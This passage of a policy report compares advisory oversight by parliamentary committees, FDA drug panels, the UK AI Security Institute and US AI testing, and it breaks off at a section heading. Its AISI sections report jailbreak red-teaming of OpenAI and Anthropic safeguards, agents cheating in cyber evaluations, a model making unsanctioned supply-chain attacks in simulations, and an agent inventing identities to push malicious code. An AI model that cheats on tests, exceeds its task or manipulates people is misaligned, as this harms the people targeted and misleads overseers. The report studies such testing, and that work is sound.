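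Much of the perfect record probably reflects prior agreement. The Prime Minister chooses the committee's members, who all come from the major parties. The intelligence and police agencies have close relationships with the committee and lend staff to its secretariat. The government, the main opposition party and the agencies have had plenty of chances to learn what the others will accept before the committee publishes anything. The government also chose this committee to examine the citizenship bill. The Greens tried and failed to send the bill to the Senate's legal affairs committee, which the government had largely stopped using for such bills.

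Moulds also considers the more cynical possibility that the government deliberately introduced bills that went too far, then retreated to win the opposition's support. If so, the amendments would reflect provisions the government had added so that it could concede them. Moulds doubts that this fully explains so many useful changes, and partly credits the committee's access to secret information and the safe setting it offered for discussing a bill's faults.

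Both accounts can be partly true. The opposition wanted to look tough on terrorism while improving the bills, and the committee let it do both. The committee's members probably did influence the details. But the committee never lost, which suggests that it didn't regularly press for more than ministers wanted to give.

Changes to the committee's own powers came much more slowly. Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull accepted proposals to widen its oversight role, but three years later the government had not introduced a bill to do so, according to The Strategist's *Government must release intelligence review*. Parliament extended the committee's remit to more intelligence agencies only in November 2025, according to a letter from the Attorney-General's Department.

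A perfect record for AISI, which also works through confidential access and close relations, would be just as hard to interpret.

### Causes and correlations

The best-supported finding is that governments accept modest requests more often. This pattern appears in separate British samples and among recommendations to the same governments, though it explains acceptance rates much better than it explains influence. Evidence from the draft bills suggests that good timing can make up for a more demanding request.

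Agreement across parties correlates fairly strongly with adoption. Monk found this after allowing for the type of committee, but in only 76 reports, and members may agree most readily on proposals that the government already likes. It is less clear whether having its own evidence helps a committee. The British Public Accounts Committee has an auditor, but it also has an ally in the Treasury, personally responsible officials and a less political subject. Nobody has separated the effects of these factors, and the Canberra committee did far worse even though it also had an auditor's reports.

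The New South Wales figures suggest that a duty to reply has little effect when ministers can ignore it without consequence. They do not show that such a duty changes decisions. When a government does reply, though, the committee at least has a commitment it can check later or a refusal it can challenge.

Follow-up probably affects implementation more than acceptance. The Treasury's first progress report appeared in January 2012, late in the session that Elston and Zhang studied, so it cannot have caused most of that session's acceptances. In Canberra, a 2002 resolution called for agencies to report each year on the recommendations they had accepted. Several committees complained that the 2008–09 reports were inadequate, and Concannon found that later reports contained the missing information, which is good evidence that follow-up improves reporting.

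No one yet knows whether it also gets more recommendations implemented. Comparing implementation rates before and after Hodge's 2010 motion could have tested this, but nobody had measured them beforehand.

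## Drug advisory committees: votes on whether to release a product

The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often vote on whether the evidence for a single product is good enough to put it on the market. This is closer to advice on launching an AI model than the advice of parliamentary committees, which is mostly about policy. Researchers can also compare each vote with a dated FDA decision.

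### How the committees work

Under the federal law reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New drugs*, a company may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so the FDA can veto a drug's release. Its advisory committees cannot veto the FDA's decision. The regulation in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee* gives the FDA's commissioner "sole discretion" over what to do after hearing a committee's advice. The commissioner also decides whether to ask for it.

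The FDA has more than 30 committees, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), and checks their members for financial conflicts of interest. Most members are doctors and scientists from outside the agency, and others represent patients, consumers or industry. The FDA also adds temporary members with relevant expertise for particular meetings. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that half of the voters at 88 meetings were temporary members. The agency can therefore choose many of the voters after it knows which drug they will judge.

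*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, describes the briefing papers that advisory committee members see. The papers summarise the evidence on safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer and the FDA's reviewers normally write separate ones. The meeting is almost always public, and outsiders can often speak. Members then vote on questions that the FDA has written and explain their votes. Some questions are directly about whether the FDA should approve the drug, while others are only about the strength of a particular trial.

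### How often the FDA follows the vote

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings with votes on drugs, devices and other medical products from 2008 to 2015. The FDA's final action went against the committee in 22 per cent of cases, and in three-quarters of those the FDA was stricter than its advisers. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided. Media coverage made no measurable difference, unlike in Monk's sample of Australian parliamentary reports.

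Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, covered 409 drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. They treated the majority vote as the recommendation, and could compare it with an FDA action in 298 cases. The two matched in 88 per cent. For new drugs, they measured agreement at two points:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA had followed it one year later | FDA had followed it by November 2022 |
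|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The later totals are smaller because they leave out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug had replaced.

By November 2022, the FDA had gone against unfavourable votes much more often than favourable ones. It had approved a third of the drugs that committees voted against and nearly all of those they voted for. This difference did not exist after one year, when 22 drugs were still unapproved despite a favourable vote and the FDA had approved eight despite an unfavourable one. At one year, the agency was therefore stricter than its advisers in 22 of 30 disagreements, or 73 per cent, almost the same share as Zhang and colleagues found with a one-year limit. By November 2022, it was more lenient in 20 of 25. The two studies seem to contradict each other mainly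 because their counts ended at different times.

At least 12 of those 20 approvals came more than a year after the vote, so the manufacturers may by then have produced the evidence the committees wanted. One committee advised the FDA to wait for trial results before approving a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab, and the agency did wait. Committees gave similar advice on two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results arrived. All three cases look the same in a count of eventual approvals, although the FDA clearly overruled its advisers only on selinexor and olaparib.

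Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait for approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Committees seldom got to judge whether the extra time had been used well, because the FDA held a second vote on only eight new drugs. Committees switched from no to yes on six of them, and the FDA approved all eight.

### Agreement without influence

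The 88 per cent agreement rate partly reflects the fact that committees usually vote for approval. They supported 147 of the 207 new drugs in the later count, so an agency that approved every drug would have agreed with them 71 per cent of the time. If the FDA had approved the same number of drugs as it did but chosen them at random, the expected agreement would have been about 62 per cent. Both figures are well below 88 per cent, so the votes clearly help to predict decisions.

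Advisory committee votes may still have little effect on what the FDA decides. The committee and the agency review the same trials, so excellent results will persuade both. Daval and colleagues add that advisers may be good at predicting what the FDA already intends, or that the FDA may organise a meeting to favour the decision it wants. Some FDA staff thought the agency held certain meetings for political cover, according to a STAT report excerpted in the National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*.

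The FDA's reviewers also give the committee their views before it votes, so some of the influence runs from the agency to its advisers. A better test would compare the reviewers' opinions from before each meeting with the committee's votes, find the drugs on which they disagreed, and see whose view prevailed. There would be far fewer cases, but each would be better evidence of the committee's influence than a case in which everyone favored the drug.

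### The aducanumab vote

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is a well-documented case of this kind. It reduces amyloid plaque, a protein build-up in the brain. Its manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an interim analysis suggested they would fail. Further analysis pointed to a benefit in Study 302 but not in Study 301. FDA and Biogen staff then worked on the data together, with at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in a year.

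They also wrote a joint briefing document for the committee. The FDA's statisticians, who doubted the evidence, received a draft two or three days before their comments were due. The agency's internal review later concluded that a joint document was inappropriate when FDA reviewers disagreed so much.

The committee met on 6 November 2020 and voted on whether Study 302, taken alone, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain, according to Biogen's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee's Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease* (2020). Ten then voted that Study 302 could not serve as the main evidence of effectiveness, and one was uncertain. Members also criticised the wording of the questions and the joint document, according to Oakes's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (2020). This clear vote against a favourable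 briefing is good evidence that a committee can form its own view.

On 7 April 2021 an internal FDA council also gave unfavourable feedback. The agency then turned to accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease to be sold based on its effect on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, in this case the reduction in amyloid plaque. The manufacturer must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. At the November meeting Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, had said that the agency was not using amyloid as such a measure, and the FDA never asked the committee about the new route. It approved the drug on 7 June, although its head of biostatistics objected.

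The same day, Dunn (2021) explained the agency's reasons to the committee's chair in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*. According to Dunn, the FDA had considered the committee's doubts about the conflicting trials, and its discussions had led it to look again at accelerated approval. If so, the committee's advice helped make a confirmatory trial a condition of the release, though it did not stop the release. The dates suggest that the internal council mattered more, because the FDA seriously considered accelerated approval only after the council met, five months after the committee's vote.

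Three committee members resigned within days. Joel Perlmutter had voted against the drug. David Knopman had worked on the trials and had not taken part in the vote, according to Newser. The third, Aaron Kesselheim, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history", as quoted in WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer’s drug approval*. Kesselheim later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, which is no reason to doubt the study's counts but is relevant to its criticism of the FDA.

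The resignations did not reverse the approval, but the drug sold badly. The label had covered all Alzheimer's patients, but in July 2021 the FDA narrowed it to emphasise those in the early stages, the group the trials had studied. Several hospitals and insurers refused to offer the drug or pay for it. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for most older Americans, limited payment to patients in approved studies. Biogen had imagined peak sales of $18 billion a year, but earned $3 million from the drug in 2021. Biogen (2024) announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, and said that the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

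The condition attached to the approval therefore never produced the intended evidence. The committee's public vote may have made it easier for insurers to refuse payment, but insurers could also read the conflicting trials, and the initial price of $56,000 a year gave them another reason to refuse. The FDA's decision to rely on plaque reduction looks somewhat better in hindsight, because lecanemab, a later drug that also targets amyloid, slowed patients' decline in a large trial and won full approval.

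### Fewer meetings, and a partial return

The FDA can avoid an awkward vote by not asking a committee for one. The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, reported that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a committee dropped from 59 to 6 per cent over roughly the same period. The FDA's rate of agreement with its committees can remain stable despite this loss of influence, because it covers only the drugs they vote on.

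In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Officials promised to publish rejection letters as they sent them. But a letter explains a decision the agency has already made, and a rejection letter would not have helped with aducanumab, which the FDA approved. The health department said companies found the meetings expensive and slow. Several companies had publicly asked for meetings, however, and at least three said the FDA had told them to prepare for one and then decided against it.

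In 2025 the FDA went against three of seven advisory committee votes, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies. It approved two drugs after unfavourable votes and rejected one after a favourable vote. *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026) compared this rate of 43 per cent with 16 per cent in 2020 to 2024. Seven votes are too few to show a new policy, because three or more disagreements would occur about 9 per cent of the time even if the underlying rate were still 16 per cent. The fall in meetings is much better evidence of a change. The consumer group Public Citizen's newsletter, *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, counted 38 meetings of all FDA committees in 2024 and 11 between January and early November 2025.

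Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, also used panels of handpicked experts. The agency cited one of these panels when it asked manufacturers to remove prominent warnings from hormone therapies. RAPS reported that Daval and Kesselheim questioned whether it was lawful to replace official committees with such panels. If a panel's members already support the commissioner's view, their agreement with the final decision is very weak evidence that they influenced it.

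The drug committees met on 30 April 2026 for the first time in nine months, to consider two cancer drug applications from AstraZeneca (BioSpace, *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*). In June a committee unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). A month later another panel narrowly supported wider use of four peptides, short chains of amino acids, despite little evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Advisers are not always more cautious than the FDA, and an agency that overrules them may be protecting the public.

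### A regulator between the adviser and the maker

As a regulator, the FDA receives advice about drugs made by others, whereas an AI developer receives advice about its own product. The FDA may want to please patients or politicians, but it does not lose sales when it refuses a drug. A developer bears the cost of postponing a launch, so it may follow advice to hold back less often than the FDA does.

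A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so an advisory committee can delay its release just by raising doubts. Where no regulator has to approve an AI model, the developer can release it while the doubts remain. Drug manufacturers also have to submit their evidence to the FDA, while AISI depends on developers voluntarily giving it access.

An AI adviser may have an easier task than a drug committee in one respect, because an AI developer can add a filter or restrict the first group of users shortly before launch. A drug manufacturer cannot change a drug's chemistry after the trials without repeating much of the work. Advice on how to release a model may therefore succeed where advice against releasing it would fail. But if the developer ignores both kinds of advice, few models have a customer as important as Medicare that can refuse to pay.

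## The UK AI Security Institute: testing by invitation

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to find out what advanced AI models can do and how people might misuse them. According to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute aims to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. Developers submit their models voluntarily, and AISI cannot stop a release.

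Bloomberg has described AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Its technical team had grown to more than 30 researchers by May 2024 (AI Security Institute, *Updates on AISI's work*). Its budget is now £80 million a year. In December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, contrasted that sum with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion a year (Business Quarter). Worldwide spending is about 25,000 times AISI's budget, but much of it pays for chips and data centres, and AISI has to examine only a small number of models.

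### What happens in a test

AISI measures what a model can do by giving it practical tasks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Harder exercises simulate an attack that takes many steps. AISI often runs these tests with the developer's filters off, to learn what the model could do if someone got past them. When AISI tests safeguards, the filters stay on and its specialists try to bypass them.

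In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a completed task does not always prove skill. Later that month, AI agents took unsanctioned actions during testing. At the time, AISI's standard practice was to give agents internet access in cyber tests, but it has since stopped, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

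OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the best-documented safeguard test. In May 2025 AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails, and its internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off some protections so that AISI could examine one layer at a time, and it left the testers' accounts open, though it would have banned a real attacker's.

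AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product or how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining its classifiers, the filters that judge whether a conversation is dangerous. It did not say how many of the reports led to a fix. By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI thought the full set of safeguards was substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

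OpenAI mentioned AISI's testing in the system cards released with the two products, but published this fuller account only in September, after both were on sale. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives the model's release date as 5 December 2024. AISI and its American counterpart had tested o1 before then, but AISI announced the results on 18 December. Unlike an FDA committee's vote, AISI's public findings often appear too late to put pressure on a launch, so any influence it has over the launch must come from private persuasion.

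### Changes that followed AISI's findings

Anthropic published its account on the same day as OpenAI. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave both government testers several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. The testers examined them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and found weaknesses before and after the launches.

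Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and trained its filters to recognise more kinds of disguised request. One universal jailbreak revealed a deeper fault, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. This is the most substantial change on record, because blocking that one jailbreak would have taken much less work. But Anthropic credited AISI and CAISI jointly, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement was due to the British testers.

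Sorted by their effect on deployment, the main cases look like this:

| Model | Safeguards repaired | Release delayed or narrowed | Release stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025) | Yes, in several layers | No known change | No |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Yes, including a restructuring | No known change | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | No known change | Narrowed to a few partners, but AISI's influence is unclear | No |
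| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | No known change | No known change | No |

AISI also briefly tested Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch, but the US government had far more influence on what happened to the model.

Some of the repairs probably would not have happened without AISI. OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours, and some of the faults would surely have been found anyway. But AISI had access that ordinary attackers and most outside testers lack, and OpenAI said this helped AISI find failures that others would have struggled to reach. Both companies had an interest in looking careful and AISI in looking useful, so their accounts may overstate its influence. Still, it is slightly embarrassing for a developer to admit that a government team kept defeating its filters, which makes the accounts somewhat more credible.

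Timing also helped, as it did for the committees that examined draft bills, because AISI was working on safeguards that the developers had not finished. The developers also already wanted what AISI was asking for, since a better filter protects a company's reputation and does not have to delay a launch.

The most worrying findings of 2026 came with no such list of repairs. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested in simulations whether the model would attack targets outside its task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had turned off the filters that OpenAI designed to block such activity, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the finding was a reason to keep the filters strong rather than to postpone the launch.

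Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs in the July tests. eWeek reported that, in the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. Anthropic and AISI each published an investigation in October. The clearest change so far has been to AISI's own test procedures.

No developer is known to have stopped a release because of AISI. But AISI does not publicly recommend for or against launches, so this doesn't show that developers have rejected advice to stop. Calculating how often they accept such advice would require knowing how many times AISI has given it, which could be zero.

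### Jailbreaks and the decision to release

In December 2025 AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of testing. Every system it tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025), although the strength of protection varied between companies. AISI's testers took far longer than before to find a universal jailbreak.

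The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described AISI's job as working with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used" in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That is true of individual vulnerabilities, but the safeguards as a whole became harder to beat but remained insecure. Even that gain may not last, because the hours a human expert needs to find a jailbreak matter less if a computer can do the searching. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

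Advice on how to release a model has therefore had some success, but advice on whether to release it would need an agreed limit on risk to succeed. If developers had treated any universal jailbreak as a reason to wait, they would have released none of the models in AISI's tests. They treat resistance to jailbreaks as a matter of degree, which is sensible for harms that require many attempts, since the company can ban the attacker along the way, but less sensible where a single success could be disastrous.

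AISI can tell a developer how long it took to break in, but there is no public standard for how long is long enough. Each developer currently sets its own limit, and a finding from AISI can persuade it that it has missed that limit. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the lack of definitions of acceptable harm first in its list of gaps, and argued that the government should decide what is acceptable and answer to Parliament for those decisions.

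### Claude Mythos Preview

The closest case to a stopped release is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic gave it to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Six days after the announcement, AISI published its own results, reporting continued improvement in capture-the-flag exercises and significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

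Publication dates are weak evidence of when testing happened. AISI tested o1 before its release but published the results 13 days after it. AISI probably also had Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, because six days is a short time to run complicated simulations, check the results and write them up.

But Anthropic may have decided on a limited release before AISI had anything to report. It had to choose its Glasswing partners and agree terms with them before the announcement, so it had probably made the decision some time earlier. Its own staff could also see what the model could do. AISI's findings supported the restriction and may have made Anthropic more confident in it, but there is no good evidence that they caused it. Nobody has published an earlier plan for a general release that AISI's results might have changed.

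### How AISI lost early access

AISI's access has never been entirely secure. At the government's AI summit in November 2023, developers agreed to testing before release. By the following year, according to Computer Weekly, a committee of MPs had raised concerns about reports that AISI had been unable to get some models in time.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access, although it had given access to similar American organisations. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release. The model was available only to approved American organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access.

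A possible reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them, and added that the developers were "American companies". Two days before the Politico report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that AISI would not get to test the new models.

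The interruption was only partial. AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September and said it had tested the model before its public release. OpenAI may have shared the model with AISI before the White House's request, or after American agencies had finished with it.

The Trump administration then withdrew the request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 1 December AISI released *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes how both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a simulated company network that AISI had built without any deliberate way in. AISI therefore had GPT-6 Astra by late September and GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November. The paper's abstract does not give the date OpenAI handed over either model, so it does not prove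 that AISI again sees every new model before launch.

As far as outsiders can tell, AISI had done nothing to lose the developers' trust in September. Its access depended on a foreign government that had much more power over the two companies than Britain did. In June, that government had briefly restricted exports of two of Anthropic's models. When two governments make conflicting requests, a company will usually comply with the one that can stop it from selling its product.

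### The debate over compulsory testing

Ministers have defended the voluntary system for several years, though their reasons have changed. In July 2025, when asked about giving AISI statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). This works for a medical tool that a hospital can test and reject, but less well for a fault in a general model, which the hospital cannot repair and may not be able to detect.

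By December 2026 the main argument against a domestic law was Business Secretary Reynolds's warning that British rules could restrict access to overseas technology. Reynolds added that Britain needs this technology to deal with AI's security risks, and that a domestic law could achieve little when companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. The government would rather seek common rules through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. It hopes for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants agreement on technical standards and independent verification. Burnham has kept open the option to introduce protections before those talks finish.

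There are two further reasons for caution. The work on OpenAI's safeguards relied on weekly meetings and specially built test versions, and a law can more easily compel a company to hand over a model than to provide that sort of help. Testing methods also differ between countries. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected to the lack of common standards between AISI and its American counterpart. These differences matter little while the results are only advice, but they would become important if a company could fail the tests.

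Supporters of compulsory testing can point to September as evidence that goodwill is not enough. Metreweli added an argument about timing at the Doha Forum on 5 December: "Released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She wanted independent evaluation before release to become as normal for AI as it is for aircraft and medicines, including for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI can examine open-weight models without permission after release, and has done so with Chinese ones, but its advice then comes too late to change the release.

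Reynolds's warning is more convincing against a demanding British approval system than against a simple duty to provide access. The leading American developers already share models with AISI, so a duty to do so would add little to their costs. But it might not have helped much in September, because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5.1 in Britain and a rule about models on the British market would not have covered it. The MPs' committee also treated access to models and the power to stop a release as separate gaps. Filling only the first would ensure that AISI had findings to give, but nobody would be obliged to act on them.

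Parliament has yet to settle the matter. The House of Lords debated an AI regulation bill on 4 June 2026, and one speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, which had called the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in October the government announced security measures that included changes to legislation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government also proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A month later the MPs' committee wrote that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI.

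The October clause can be reconciled with Reynolds's position in December, because a government can want the power to test a particular company's models without requiring every developer to submit every model. Such a power would be most useful when a developer refused access. If the US government had asked for the refusal, the developer would have to disobey one of the two governments, and British ministers would have to decide whether to enforce their own law.

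## US government testing and the releases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Like AISI, the US government's testing centre tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot stop a release. But it is part of the Department of Commerce, which also administers American export controls. In June 2026 the department used those controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. About two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, and OpenAI agreed. Because the centre advises on behalf of a government that can also issue orders, it is hard to tell whether a developer that cooperates has been persuaded or is trying to avoid an order.

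### The testing centre and its agreements

The centre opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026, so it was still CAISI during that summer's events. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards.

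OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the centre since August 2024. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the centre has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes these as covering pre-release evaluations and other research. The work focuses on cyber attacks and on biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

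By then the centre had completed at least 40 evaluations. That number measures its activity, but judging its influence would also require knowing what it asked of developers and how they responded. The best evidence of influence from before 2026 is still Anthropic's restructuring of its safeguards, for which CAISI and AISI share credit.

### The executive order of June 2026

On its first day, the second Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era requirement that AI companies give the government their safety tests, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software weaknesses then gave officials a reason to reconsider.

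President Trump signed the resulting order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June, according to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Some sources give a different date, which may be partly because the government printed the order on 5 June. Less than two weeks before signing it, Trump had refused to sign a very similar draft because he worried it would hold back innovation. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days of early access to a model. Some people in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

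The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up classified tests of models' cyber skills and a voluntary framework for developers. The tests would include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models cross it. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the first outside users. The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with those first users, so the general public might wait much longer.

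CAISI does not appear in the order. The Secretary of Commerce has a consulting role, exercised through the director of NIST, which BGR notes was absent from the May draft. Some officials wanted the traditional security agencies to take charge, according to reports cited in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Davis Wright Tremaine still expected CAISI to do much of the work because many of the government's experts were there.

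The section on testing also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for releasing a model. This limits only what agencies may create under that section, though a White House official later cited it as a bar on federal licensing. Elsewhere, the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Export control was one of those powers, and the Commerce Department used it ten days later.

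### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of approved partners. Anthropic disclosed that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), no tester had completed one, although the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours trying. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had also told the government several times about the planned launch, and that the government had not objected.

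The objection came from outside the official tests. Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

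The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of 12 June:

| Question | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What did the government want? | A fix for the jailbreak, or the model's withdrawal | Both models offline within 90 minutes |
| When did it ask? | In hours of talks from early on Friday | At 1 p.m., with no earlier warning |
| What had the testers found? | A way to reach dangerous cyber capabilities | A few minor weaknesses that other models could also find |
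| Why did the talks fail? | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused both options | The government gave no details and had misunderstood the finding |

The administration's version comes mainly from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the government acted only after Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying the government imposed the control "reluctantly". Much of Anthropic's version comes from an unnamed source, though the company's public statement supports its description of the finding.

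The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In both, Anthropic declined to take the model down when the government first asked. Anthropic also believed that the jailbreak revealed no real flaw, and officials could easily have taken this as a refusal to fix one. The accounts conflict mainly over whether Anthropic had any warning before the afternoon call. If the 90-minute deadline is accurate, the offer of a fix meant little, because Anthropic would have had to train and test a new filter in that time.

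Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5.21 p.m. The company now needed government approval before letting any foreign national use either model, and could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. American rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even within the United States, so the directive covered many of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

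This was the first known use of American export controls against a specific advanced AI model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", since Congress had not written the relevant powers for publicly available AI systems. That weakness did not help Anthropic much in June, because a company that keeps a model online while it argues about the law risks prosecution. Even a legally doubtful power can therefore work as a veto for a few weeks.

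### Whether the jailbreak was the cause

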